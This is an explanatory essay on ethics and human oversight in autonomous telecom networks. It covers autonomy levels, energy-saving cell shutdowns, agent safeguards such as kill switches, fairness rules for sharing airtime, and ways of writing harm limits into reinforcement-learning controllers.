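# Ethical Constraints and Human Oversight in Autonomous Telecom and Infrastructure Networks

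## How telecom networks make decisions without people

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network in which software monitors the equipment, works out what needs to change and makes the change, so people do fewer of these steps themselves. Operators want this mainly because of workload. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes companies that run equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and get more alarms in a day than control-room staff can take in. Some decisions also come too quickly for people to make. A base station, for example, has about a millisecond to decide how to send the next burst of data to a phone.

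### Cells, slices, intents and agents

Phones connect to the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas on masts and rooftops and the computing equipment that drives them. Transport links connect the RAN to the core network, which routes calls and data and checks who may use the service. Engineers divide the RAN into cells. A cell is the area that one transmitter serves and the radio capacity that phones there share. Neighbouring cells overlap, and the network transfers a moving phone's connection from one to the next.

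A slice is a virtual network that has its own service guarantees but shares equipment with other slices. One slice might offer short delays for gaming while another, using the same masts, offers high reliability for the emergency services. RCR Wireless' *Ericsson update* (2026) reports these examples from the speed-test company Ookla and calls slicing "still in its infancy".

Operators increasingly steer networks through intents, which are machine-readable statements of what the network should achieve that leave out the steps for achieving it. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by the mobile operator alliance NGMN, gives the example "Maintain 15 ms latency." The report separates the intent, which staff write, from the goals that software derives from it. These goals may last only minutes and change with the traffic.

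Broadly, an agent is any software that chooses network actions, from a small trained model to a system built on a large language model. The industry often reserves the word for software that reasons about its situation and can adapt. Most agents work inside a closed loop, in which software measures the network, decides on a change, makes it and measures again.

### Switching off a cell at night

Take two overlapping cells of equal capacity in a business district, with round numbers chosen for illustration. At one in the morning cell A carries 4% of the traffic it could handle and cell B carries 15%. The operator's intent is to use less electricity without slowing anyone's connection. An energy-saving application then works through these steps:

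1. It reads the load on both cells, the number of active connections, the signal strengths that phones report and the power each radio draws.
2. From the same hours in earlier weeks it predicts that cell A will stay below 6% until five o'clock and cell B below 20%.
3. It works out that cell B, with both cells' traffic, would reach 26% at most. The operator has set a ceiling of 50%, so the plan is acceptable.
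4. The network hands the phones on cell A over to cell B, and the application switches cell A off.
5. It measures cell B again and compares load, speeds and dropped connections with the prediction.
6. At five o'clock, or sooner if cell B passes the ceiling, it switches cell A back on.

If cell A's radio draws 300 watts when nearly idle and 50 watts in sleep mode, switching it to sleep mode for four hours a night saves one kilowatt-hour. Ten thousand such cells would save ten megawatt-hours a night.

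The fifth step makes this a closed loop, but the loop corrects only what the application measures. If a late train fills the street with people, cell B's load rises and cell A comes back on. An idle phone in a basement that only cell A could reach, however, drops out of the measurements. Cell B's figures still look healthy, and the phone's owner may be unable to call an ambulance.

Energy-saving loops already run in live networks. Ericsson (2025) reports that its Predictive Cell Energy Management software has run in TDC NET's Danish network since May 2024 and has cut energy use per gigabyte by about 5% in the area it covers, saving roughly 800 megawatt-hours. These are the vendor's own figures, and Ericsson does not specify whether the software switches whole cells off or uses milder measures. A radio draws much of its power regardless of load, so energy per gigabyte falls when traffic grows,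 even without the software, and Ericsson describes no comparison with cells that did not use it.

### Where the software runs, and how fast

In an older network, the energy-saving application would usually be part of the equipment vendor's management system. Open RAN, an architecture that lets operators combine radio hardware and software from different suppliers, adds the RAN Intelligent Controller, a common platform for such applications. Deutsche Telekom describes the controller as the component that lets third-party applications carry out closed-loop automation in the RAN.

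The two types of applications differ in speed. rApps run on loops that take more than a second, and often minutes or hours. An rApp can plan which cells to put to sleep overnight, for example. xApps run on loops of roughly 10 milliseconds to a second, and might steer individual phones between cells as conditions change. (One NGMN passage describes rApps as running "in near-real-time", a label that Open RAN engineers normally use for xApps.) The base station itself makes any decisions faster than 10 milliseconds.

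The company that develops an rApp may be different from the one that built the radios or the one that runs the network. In early 2026 the two large equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia agreed to let each other's automation applications work on their platforms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ericsson and Nokia Align Automation Platforms to Speed Autonomous Network Development* (2026). Products from different suppliers need to be tested together, and much of that testing happens off the live network. When Deutsche Telekom and its partners tested an rApp from AirHop Communications, which assigns the numbers phones use to tell cells apart, the application ran on Juniper's controller while Keysight supplied a simulated network. Passing such a test is evidence that the products work together and that the application does its job under the scripted conditions.

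### The six autonomous network levels

TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, grades network autonomy from 0 to 5. The level depends on how many of five activities software has taken over from people: monitoring what is happening, analyzing the cause, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and setting the intent behind the other four.

| Level | What the software does | What the person still does |
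|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Displays data and alarms | Diagnoses, decides and makes every change |
| 1, assisted | Runs repetitive steps that staff have scripted | Diagnoses, decides and does the remaining steps |
| 2, partial | Carries out changes in limited tasks under fixed rules | Writes the rules and takes the decisions |
| 3, conditional | Monitors and executes; shares in analysis and decisions | Sets the objective, approves major decisions, coordinates between parts of the network |
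| 4, high | Monitors, analyses, decides and executes in selected scenarios | Sets the objective, with some help from software, and handles exceptions |
| 5, full | Does all of this in every scenario and sets its own intents | Has no required part in operation |

The night-time loop could sit at several of these levels, even with the same radios and prediction model. It would be at level 2 or 3 if an engineer approved each evening's list of cells. It would resemble level 4 if the engineer set only the aim and the ceiling on cell B, and the system alerted them only when something unusual happened.

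TM Forum assesses the autonomy level of one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN, though press releases tend to obscure this. For example, the test laboratory EANTC examined a system of Huawei routers and management software. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* lists the system's scores as 4.0 for setting up services, 3.8 for optimisation and 3.6 for handling faults.

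### How far operators have got

NGMN estimates that most operators were at level 2 or 3 in August 2026. Telecoms Tech News cites a TM Forum survey in which 21% of respondents put themselves at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That is slow progress, given that 81% of operators aim for level 4 or higher by 2030.

Some operators have reached Level 4, but only in parts of their operations. Since June 2025, operators have been able to submit their self-assessments for an independent audit, according to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* (2025). Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* reports 48 certificates, including some for levels below 4. Operators put the most effort into handling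 faults, which account for about 55% of all assessments, according to Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*.

One of the more advanced cases is in Malaysia, where the state-owned company Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) has a 5G network that several mobile brands share. In October 2025, DNB obtained a level 4 validation for service assurance, covering a system that manages data speeds. Technuter's *DNB and Ericsson achieve level 4 autonomous RAN Fault Management* (2026) reported a second validation on 17 November 2026, for fault management in the radio access network (RAN). Voice&Data reports that this validation covers only three of the five fault categories in TM Forum's evaluation (equipment, communications and environmental faults). Citing TM Forum's public list of October 2026, it also reports that DNB is one of six operators with two "partial" level 4 validations.

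DNB says the three categories make up 98% of its day-to-day incidents, which leaves 2% outside the validated scope. That 2% could account for a larger share of the harm, because the rare faults may well be the ones that take longest to repair or cut off the most people. Voice&Data presents faster repair as a purpose of the system but gives no measured repair times, so the validation is better evidence of what the software can do alone than of how much it has improved the service.

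The phrase "without human intervention" also needs care. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a level 4 validation in June 2026 for a system that deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless connections. According to NBN Co's supplier, Ericsson (2026), the validation covers only service assurance for a single service. Telecoms Tech News points out that the claim applies to the standard operational flow, which leaves open how often events fall outside it and who is on duty when they do. The same article cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

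### What language models add

A rule-based controller follows conditions written by an engineer, such as switching a cell off after midnight if its load is under 5%. Engineers can predict what it will do, but it can't handle situations that no rule covers. A learned controller replaces the fixed conditions with a model trained on network data. SoftBank and Ericsson demonstrated one on SoftBank's commercial 5G network in Japan (SoftBank, 2026), where it handles link adaptation, the continual adjustment of a transmission to the quality of each phone's signal. Such a model can pick up finer patterns than a list of rules can, but only within the single job its designers gave it.

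Agents built on language models can take an objective in ordinary words, read trouble tickets and manuals alongside measurements, plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. In the night-time example, the energy-saving application forecasts demand from past traffic, so it would have missed a street festival. An agent could find the festival in the city's events calendar and tell the application to leave cell A on.

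NGMN describes a longer example. A supervising agent receives a customer complaint and passes it to an agent for the radio access network (RAN) to investigate. The RAN agent delegates part of the work to a more specialised agent, then returns a probable cause in the radio network, with limited confidence. The supervising agent then consults the core network's agent, which may suggest a different cause and a conflicting repair. The supervising agent compares the two answers, resolves any conflict and, if necessary, sends an engineer to the site. Existing automation generally doesn't span both the RAN and the core network, so staff have to combine the findings by hand.

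The workflow illustrates a target state and does not describe a trial. In *Agentic AI in telecoms*, Okeleke (2026) found in August that most operators were still piloting such agents.

NGMN expects the new agents to sit above the older controllers and use them as tools. Language models would do the slower reasoning, while proven software with predictable behaviour would keep running the fast control loops. One reason is that a language model can produce what the alliance calls "hallucinated commands", instructions that look valid but have no basis in the state of the network.

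### What the operators' alliance asks for

The alliance, which does not set standards, makes 24 requests of the industry in its report: twelve to standards bodies and open-source communities, six to operators and six to vendors. Many concern control over the agents. Each agent should have a provable identity, a narrow role and permissions that expire when its task ends. Before a change reaches the live network, the agent should test it on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network), and a final filter should inspect the resulting command. Engineers need a way to reverse changes, and a kill switch that shuts an agent down in an orderly way and preserves its logs.

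NGMN also wants operators to start agents in a supervised mode and give them more freedom as their records improve. It concedes that the industry has not agreed on how to measure trustworthiness. Learning makes trustworthiness harder to measure, since an agent that passed certification may no longer pass after it has adapted.

Two of the gaps the report identifies directly affect control-room staff. Existing frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive escalations or override an agent while it is working, and many of the dashboards they would need do not exist yet. Agents from different vendors also lack a widely adopted common language, which the alliance believes rules out true multi-vendor autonomy for now. The report sets out what prospective buyers require and supports it with argument and worked scenarios, but it contains no trial showing that the safeguards would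 work together in a live network.

Four issues remain open for cell A. The first is limits, or what the application may never sacrifice for a lower electricity bill. The second is oversight, or what an engineer can usefully do about a decision that software makes at one in the morning. The third is accountability, or who answers for a failed call when different companies wrote the application, built the radio and run the network. The fourth is privacy, because the forecast depends on records of when and where people use their phones.

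## Which network decisions are ethical decisions

Many decisions in network software are purely technical. AirHop's cell-numbering application, for example, has to keep neighbouring cells from sharing a number, because a clash would disrupt connections for everyone nearby. Nobody benefits from a clash, so engineers only need an assignment that works. Switching off a cell at night is an ethical decision because the operator saves electricity while someone using a phone in a basement loses their connection.

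As a rough test, a choice is technical if everyone affected would rank the options in the same order. If they would rank them differently, the choice distributes benefit or harm among them, and that distribution may be unfair. In a congested cell, the software chooses whose data waits. When power runs short after a storm, it chooses which area loses coverage first. In fraud detection, it makes automated decisions about people by choosing which accounts to block. A stricter threshold stops more criminals but also cuts off more honest customers.

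Technical and ethical decisions aren't always easy to tell apart, because a technical choice about one phone can affect others. When a phone has a weak signal, the base station sends its data in a sturdier but slower form. The slower transmission takes up more airtime, so other phones in the cell wait longer.

Equipment makers tend to see little ethical risk in network decisions. Ericsson's *Ethical AI frameworks*, written when the EU AI Act was still a proposal, calls two of the company's uses of AI low-risk. One controls antennas remotely and raised download speeds by 12%, and the other saves up to 13% of the power used in the radio network. The paper argues that regulation should depend on how severe a failure would be, since a fault in software that controls anaesthetics during heart surgery matters far more than a fault in the thermostat in the hospital's toilets. It also quotes Virginia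 Dignum, a former member of the EU's expert group on AI, who said the group's ethics guidelines were not concerned with systems that determine network capacity.

The point about severity is a good one, but we can't tell from a 12% rise in speed who got the increase or whether anyone lost by it. Dignum's remark is about the scope of the guidelines and doesn't settle whether capacity decisions can do harm. Nezami, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Connectivity to Autonomy*, warn that biased models could favour particular groups or places when they allocate resources and prioritise traffic, and that feedback could make the bias worse. They argue this without an experiment, but the mechanism is easy to imagine. People in a village with poor service use less data, so a forecasting model predicts low demand there and the operator adds capacity elsewhere.

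### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating these choices as ethical ones runs as follows:

1. Every rule for sharing capacity favours someone.
2. The operator could have chosen another rule.
3. A choice that favours some people over others, when there was an alternative, needs a justification.
4. So the operator's choice of rule needs a justification.

Not every rule for sharing capacity favours someone. At three in the morning there may be enough capacity for everybody, and any sensible rule will give people what they ask for. Even under congestion, different rules can produce the same result. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, show that when connections compete for a single link and are weighted equally, a broad class of rules gives each the same share.

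The rules divide capacity differently when some users take more resources to serve than others. Mo and Walrand call the fair division "a matter of controversy" in a network of two links in a row, where each link carries one local connection and a third connection crosses both. The long connection uses capacity on both links, so slowing it down would free capacity for both local users and raise the total speed. Giving all three connections the same speed seems fair but produces a lower total. The premise therefore holds only when capacity is scarce and users differ in what it takes to serve them. Under those conditions, every rule leaves somebody worse off than another rule would.

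The operator's freedom to choose also has limits. No rule can give a distant phone the same speed as a nearby one without using more network capacity, the vendor's software may offer only a few settings, and the law excludes some options. But the operator usually still has some choice, even if only of which product to buy. A person still chose the rule that determines which phone gets each millisecond, even though nobody makes those decisions individually. According to GSMA's *AI Ethical principles*, a guide from the mobile operators' trade association, the Australian operator Telstra wants a named person to answer for setting and balancing a system's objectives, and it stays responsible for the performance of systems it buys from others.

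The third premise is the most open to dispute, since a bakery favours early risers and nobody expects it to justify that ethically. Networks are different because people depend on them for work and to call for help, some places have only one usable operator, and operators hold exclusive, state-licensed rights to radio frequencies. These reasons matter more for an emergency call than for an online game, so higher stakes should require more justification. A sentence in a published policy might be enough to justify slower video in the evening, but cutting off a valley's only mast requires much more.

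This conclusion doesn't imply that any particular rule is wrong. An operator can also justify a rule once, without defending each of the millions of decisions that follow from it.

### Sharing airtime between a city user and a village user

Suppose two people share the airtime of one mast. The city user is close to the mast and would get 10 megabits per second (Mb/s) with all the airtime. The village user is far away and would get 2 Mb/s. Moving one percentage point of airtime from the city user to the village user reduces the city user's speed by 0.1 Mb/s and increases the village user's by only 0.02 Mb/s.

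Engineers often describe the options with a family of rules known as alpha-fairness. The operator picks a number α (alpha), which is zero or more, and then looks for the division with the highest score U. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the speeds of the n users:

U = [x₁^(1−α) + x₂^(1−α) + … + xₙ^(1−α)] / (1−α), if α is not 1

U = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ, if α is 1

The number α sets how much extra weight a slower user gets. If a city user has 5 Mb/s and a village user has 1 Mb/s, a small gain for the village user counts 5^α times as much as the same gain for the city user. The two gains count equally at α = 0, but the village user's gain counts five times as much at α = 1 and 25 times as much at α = 2.

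| Rule | α | City user's airtime | City speed (Mb/s) | Village speed (Mb/s) | Total (Mb/s) | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 83% | 8.33 | 0.33 | 8.67 | 0.54 |
| Proportional fairness | 1 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 31% | 3.09 | 1.38 | 4.47 | 0.87 |
| Equal rates | towards infinity | 17% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.00 |

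Proportional fairness gives each person half the airtime, which yields rates of 5 for the city user and 1 for the village user. At that point, moving airtime to the village user takes five times as many megabits from the city user as it gives the village user, but each of the village user's megabits counts five times as much, so the two effects cancel out. Equal rates would require giving the village user five-sixths of the airtime, which would cut the total to a third of its maximum.

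No division in the table is neutral. Users cannot have both equal airtime and equal speeds, so the operator first has to decide what to equalise.

### What Jain's index measures

The last column is a fairness score that Jain, Chiu and Hawe, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

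For speeds of 5 and 1, the top line is 6², or 36, and the bottom line is 2 × (25 + 1), or 52, so the index is 36 / 52, or about 0.69. Engineers use the index to compare ways of allocating network resources, balancing load and controlling congestion, according to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025).

The index is easy to misread because its lowest possible score depends on the number of users. That minimum is 1/n for n users, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes, so with two users the index can't fall below 0.5. The maximum-total rule therefore scores 0.5 even though it gives the village user nothing. Jain and colleagues explain that a score of 0.10 means a system is unfair to 90% of its users, which holds if a tenth of users share everything equally and the others get nothing.

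Jain's index also doesn't measure how much people receive, so two users with 0.01 Mb/s each score a perfect 1. It doesn't account for demand either. If the village user only wants 1 Mb/s, proportional fairness satisfies her completely but still scores 0.69. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* argues for measuring satisfaction against what each user asked for and what the network had available.

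Users who drop out of the measurements can distort the score further. Three users with speeds of 5, 5 and 0 have an index of 0.67. If the third user's phone loses contact and the network stops counting her, the index rises to 1. A dashboard could therefore show fairness improving on the night cell A entered sleep mode.

Different fairness indices can rank the same allocations in opposite orders. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* uses Jain's index and a measure derived from Atkinson's index of inequality to compare several ways of dividing one resource. Higher scores mean fairer results on both. One division scores 1 on Jain's index and 0.844 on the Atkinson measure, while another scores 0.882 on Jain's index and 0.965 on the Atkinson measure. An operator that promises to "maximise fairness" therefore has to say which index it means, and choosing one is a value judgement.

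### The moral views behind the rules

Maximising total speed resembles utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, but the two match only if every megabit does the same amount of good. The village user's first megabit might let her make a video call, while the city user would barely notice losing his tenth. If well-being grows with the logarithm of speed, its sum is what proportional fairness maximises, so a utilitarian could well prefer 5 and 1 to 10 and 0.

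Equal rates correspond to the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Operational Research* (2023) traces the rule to the philosopher John Rawls and his difference principle, which concerns the worst-off individual or social class. A weak radio signal does not reliably identify the worst-off, because the village user with the weak signal may be a wealthy person at a weekend house.

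Proportional fairness gives the same result as the Nash bargaining solution, a model of the deal two people would strike if both got nothing when talks failed. Its supporters derive it from axioms, which are basic conditions a fair deal should meet. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out that the derivation relies on the strong assumption that the sizes of different people's benefits cannot be compared. In the airtime example, suppose the village user is a doctor on call and each megabit does ten times as much good when she uses it. Multiplying her benefit by ten adds the same constant to the score of every division, so the rule still gives her exactly half the airtime.

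None of these rules takes into account need, urgency or desert, meaning what people have earned or are owed. A message to a doctor can't wait until morning the way a software update can. The village user may pay the same monthly price as the city user for a fifth of the speed, and might reasonably think the operator owes her something.

Mo and Walrand's general version lets the operator give each user a weight. If the village user's weight is three and the city user's is one, proportional fairness gives the village user three-quarters of the airtime, and their speeds become 2.5 and 1.5 Mb/s respectively. Someone still has to decide that the village user should count three times as much, and the network needs a way to detect when that weight should apply. Even a large weight is risky for emergency calls, because enough ordinary traffic could outweigh it, so a hard constraint suits them better.

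There's no agreed way to pick α. *Operational Research* suggests that a threshold parameter in a competing family of rules may be easier to interpret in practice. A customer might understand a promise such as "nobody falls more than 2 Mb/s behind", but it would be harder to explain why α is 2.

### How net neutrality limits the choice

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat traffic alike, regardless of who sends it or what it contains. The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 permits everyday traffic management only if it is transparent and proportionate and reflects technical differences between types of traffic. An operator can give video calls shorter delays than software downloads, but it can't favour its own video service over a competitor's. It may block or slow traffic in special circumstances, such as an attack on the network or exceptional congestion, but it must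 still treat equivalent traffic equally.

The regulation does little to settle the airtime case. Every rule in the table depends on radio conditions, not content, so neutrality appears to allow them all. Operators can also sell faster plans at higher prices. The regulation mainly prevents them from favouring one sender or application over another for commercial reasons.

It also bars operators from managing traffic by monitoring the content of messages, so they can't read messages to find out which are requests for help. They may instead offer a separate service with guaranteed quality, provided the network has enough capacity to do so without degrading ordinary internet access. European regulators give voice calls over 4G as an example of such a service, but it is less clear how many network slices would qualify.

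The limits vary by country. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down the national rules in January 2025, but some states, such as California, have their own.

Researchers who want to make networks more ethical also aim for equal treatment. *Sustainability in Telecommunication Networks and Key Value Indicators* (Pintor, Atzori and Iera, 2025) says that operators of a sustainable network should not treat traffic differently depending on the user. The survey also describes networks that reconfigure themselves to suit the values each customer selects. These aims conflict whenever one customer's preferences affect the service another receives.

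### The 2022 framework for 6G

*Ethically Responsible and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems for 6G* (*IEEE Network*, 2022) is an early attempt to put values into the design of self-managing networks. It proposes building an "ethical platform" for AI projects into the system's design, along with a closed loop that reduces human intervention. Its case study is edge offloading, in which a phone or car sends a computing job to a nearby server.

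Offloading raises the same problem as airtime, because the server can take only so many jobs and a rule that minimises average delay may keep turning away the same users. The abstract presents the case study as a demonstration that the framework is practical, but it mentions no measure of fairness or harm and no comparison with a system built without the platform. Judging by the abstract, the case study shows that the framework can be applied to a use case, but not whether anyone was treated better as a result.

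*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide to running AI projects, also uses the phrase "ethical platform." Its platform consists of values for judging whether a project is permissible, four principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), and a governance process that applies both throughout the work. If the 6G framework means something similar, its platform mainly governs how a team builds the software. A team could follow the process carefully and still have to decide whose job the server rejects.

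### Key value indicators in European 6G projects

European research projects have since tried to measure values more directly. Operators already track key performance indicators, such as speed and delay. A key value indicator measures progress towards a social goal, such as including more people or cutting emissions.

Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators from several projects. ADROIT6G groups its indicators under innovation, democracy and ecosystem. Hexa-X uses 18 as proxies for sustainability, inclusion, flexibility and trustworthiness. An association of European 6G companies and researchers starts from six uses of the technology, so its list includes emergency response times in remote areas and how much control patients report having over their medical data. The terms differ too, even between Hexa-X and its successor, Hexa-X-II, which uses "key value indicators" for what Hexa-X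 calls "key values".

These are all definitions of what to measure. The survey's tables contain no measurements from a live network or a simulation, and its text states that there is no generally accepted list of metrics.

The definitions vary widely in precision. ADROIT6G measures energy efficiency as energy used per bit, which software can calculate continuously. Its fairness indicator assesses whether the network makes decisions free from discrimination and bias, but has no unit or formula. ADROIT6G measures trust through interviews and surveys. Pintor and colleagues distinguish indicators that sensors can report in real time from those that need a formal audit or assessment. A closed loop that runs every few minutes can use sensor readings, but an annual survey comes too late to affect its decisions.

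That imbalance could do harm in the airtime example. Assume the transmitter draws the same power however it divides its time. The maximum-total rule delivers 10 Mb/s in total and equal rates deliver 3.33, so maximising the total uses a third of the energy per bit. A network that optimised only energy per bit would leave the village user with nothing. Hexa-X's "percentage of population reached" might not reveal the problem, because she is within range of the mast.

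Unlike the fairness formulas, the survey's proposed format for an indicator includes a field for the conditions under which its target applies, such as ordinary operation or disaster recovery, so an operator could suspend an energy target during a flood. If customers and providers want different things, Pintor and colleagues suggest that weights could set the priorities.

Other projects have focused on how engineers design the technology. The EU project 6G4Society produced a framework for judging whether people accept a technology, covering their values and trust as well as their use of it, according to Martel Innovate, whose chief executive, Monique Calisti, coordinated the project. Calisti says the project showed that societal values can become practical tools for development. This is the project's own assessment, and a tool for planning research would need more work to become a rule that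 a scheduler can run.

### Can a network apply a judgement that people have made?

Some engineers think the idea of machines making ethical decisions is premature. In an interview for TelecomTV's *Fully automated networks with no human touch are (still) sci-fi*, Diego Lopez, a technology expert at the Spanish operator Telefónica and then chair of a European standards group on network automation, said that AI able to make ethical decisions was "more about sci-fi than anything else at this moment".

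The objection needs some care now that agents can use language models, which readily produce moral arguments for one repair over another. It holds up better as an objection about authority. Nobody elected the software or agreed to let it set priorities, and it can't answer for the result as a person can. A network can also cause a moral problem without making a moral judgement, as when a scheduler set to α = 0 cuts off the village user with a few lines of arithmetic.

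Lopez's own account contains the usual reply, that people make the judgement and the network applies it. He sees people defining goals and high-level policies while machines handle the repetitive work that they do faster and more reliably than people. Nurit Sprecher of Nokia, the group's vice-chair, likewise expected people mostly to provide the business intent. This works quite well for the two users sharing airtime. A manager can compare the outcomes in the table, choose proportional fairness and explain why, and the base station then applies her choice every millisecond.

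The manager's rule works less well in situations she didn't foresee. If a flood traps a hundred people in one cell's coverage area, and a volunteer is organising rescue boats through an ordinary messaging app, proportional fairness gives the volunteer 1% of the airtime, the same as someone watching videos. The emergency services may have their own slice, but the volunteer isn't on it, and the operator can't lawfully read her messages to find out what she is doing. The network has applied the rule correctly, but the manager would probably be appalled by the result.

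Conflicts between values are harder still, because people may have approved each value without ranking them. For example, one policy requires the network to save energy at night, and another requires it to keep every home reachable. Suppose the operator resolves the conflict with a weight that treats one home without service for a night as equivalent to 10 kilowatt-hours. If switching off a cell saves one kilowatt-hour, the software will do it whenever it estimates the chance of cutting off a home at less than 10%. If there are ten thousand such cells, each with a 5% chance of cutting off one home, the software will switch them all off, and an average of 500 homes will lose service each night. Every decision follows the approved weight, but the person who set it probably didn't consider that 500 homes could lose service.

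Supporters of formal methods can answer that the arithmetic exposed the problem. An engineer who switched cells off by instinct might never have noticed the 500 homes, whereas others can challenge and change an explicit weight. Formal derivations also show which assumption a critic needs to reject. For example, *Operational Research* notes that the result of one derivation of alpha-fairness depends largely on a single axiom.

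Moral particularists doubt that any list of values and weights could be complete, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, high data use is a sensible reason to slow a customer's connection on an ordinary evening, but a poor one if she is sending a hospital a video of an injured child. An operator can add that case to the rules once somebody has thought of it, but particularists expect that there will always be other cases the rules don't cover.

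Formal rules are most convincing where the values are few, the measurements cover the people affected, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Sharing ordinary evening traffic comes close to meeting these conditions, but the flood and the sleeping cells don't. For cases like those, the useful question is at which stages and at what level people need to step in, which Lopez raises in the same interview.

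## Writing ethical limits into the optimisation

The operator that treated one home without service as equivalent to 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) used a penalty. It expressed the harm as an amount of electricity, which the software could weigh against the electricity saved. An operator can instead cap the average amount of harm or ban certain actions outright. The choice matters most for controllers that learn, because engineers don't write their individual decisions in advance.

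Most of the controllers below use reinforcement learning. The software observes the state of the network, such as the load on each cell, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number such as the energy saved. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, to collect more reward. A harm that doesn't change the reward has no effect on what the controller learns.

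### Penalties, constraints and bans

A penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the harm. If r is the energy saved, c is the harm and w is the penalty per unit of harm, the controller learns to maximise the expected total of r − w × c. Training proceeds as usual, and nothing enforces a limit afterwards. If the finished controller does more harm than the operator expected, an engineer has to raise w and train it again.

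A constrained Markov decision process keeps the harm separate from the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a problem by its states, its actions, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. The constrained version adds a cost c for harm and a limit d on its expected total. The task is to find the policy π (pi) that solves:

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

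Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, Σ sums over the whole period, and E is the average over all possible outcomes under the policy.

Learning algorithms often solve this in its Lagrangian form, which moves the cost into the objective with an adjustable price, λ (lambda):

L(π, λ) = E[Σ r] − λ × (E[Σ c] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the price that makes it as small as possible. After each batch of experience it updates the price, using a step size η (eta):

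new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The algorithm raises the penalty weight while the controller exceeds the limit and lowers it while the controller stays below. The operator can therefore state the limit in units of harm and let the algorithm set the weight. But the weight usually influences the controller only during training, so once the controller is in use, it keeps to the limit only as well as its policy has learned to.

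A ban rules out particular actions in particular states. Software called a shield checks each action the controller proposes against the ban, and blocks or replaces the forbidden ones. The shield can also run during training, so that the controller never tries a forbidden action on real customers. It must predict which actions lead to a forbidden state, so its reliability depends on how accurate those predictions are.

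### Six kilowatt-hours against an emergency call

Take a cell larger than cell A, which saves 6 kWh if it stays off all night. With the cell off, an average of 0.002 emergency calls fail each night, or one in every 500 nights. The operator has set a limit of 0.0005. (All these numbers are invented.)

Under a penalty of w kWh per failed call, a night with the cell off is worth 6 − 0.002 × w kWh. The controller therefore switches the cell off every night if w is below 3,000 and never if w is above 3,000. At exactly 3,000 all options score the same, so no fixed penalty makes the controller switch the cell off on only some nights. At 20 cents per kWh, the 3,000 kWh threshold is equivalent to €600 per failed emergency call, a figure few operators would want to defend in public.

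Under the constraint, the best policy is instead to switch the cell off one night in four, which saves an average of 1.5 kWh a night. If the cell is off for a share p of the nights, the expected number of failed calls is 0.002 × p, which stays within the limit of 0.0005 as long as p is at most 25%.

The price update shows where the 25% comes from. Suppose λ starts at 2,900 and η is 400,000. The price is below 3,000, so the controller keeps the cell off. That exceeds the limit by 0.0015, so the price rises by 600 to 3,500. The controller then keeps the cell on. That is 0.0005 below the limit, so the price falls by 200 a round, to 3,300, 3,100 and then 2,900, where the cycle starts again. The cell is off in one round out of four.

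The average over all rounds meets the limit, but each round's policy is either "always off" or "never off". Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, so the swings are usually smaller. Still, an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment could deploy a controller that exceeds the limit fourfold.

### How an average can hide a village

Suppose four villages each have one such cell and no other coverage. The operator limits failed calls to an average of 0.0005 per village per night.

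| Rule | Village 1's cell | The other three cells | Energy saved per night | Expected failed calls per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2,000 kWh | Always off | Always off | 24 kWh | 2.92 |
| Penalty of 4,000 kWh | Always on | Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Average limit, shared risk | Off one night in four | Off one night in four | 6 kWh | 0.73 |
| Average limit, concentrated risk | Always off | Always on | 6 kWh | 0.73 |
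| Ban on removing the last emergency coverage | Always on | Always on | 0 | 0 |

The two ways of meeting the average limit save the same amount of energy and lead to the same number of failed calls, so the formula gives them the same score. If village 1's radio used slightly more electricity than the others, the optimiser would switch that cell off every night, and its residents would bear all the risk.

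A separate limit for each village would spread the risk, but each village would still lose emergency coverage one night in four. Another option is to train for the group that does worst. *Hybrid Responsible AI-Stochastic Approach for SLA Compliance in Multivendor 6G Networks* (Figetakis and Hussein, 2026) reports 60.5% accuracy for the worst group, compared with 21.5% under standard training. The test was a classification task on 1,000 synthetic data points and involved no radio control. Someone must also define the groups first, and if a hamlet shares a group with a large town, the group's average could still hide poor results for the hamlet.

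Averages over time can also hide gaps in service. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, note that a standard fairness score can be the same for a user who gets steady service and one who gets all of it in the first 60% of the period. They divide the period into shorter windows to discourage such gaps. They also point out that a limit on expected cost may permit violations in individual runs. When the trained controller is in use, they block actions that would exceed the energy or handover budget, because learned penalties alone don't guarantee that those budgets are met.

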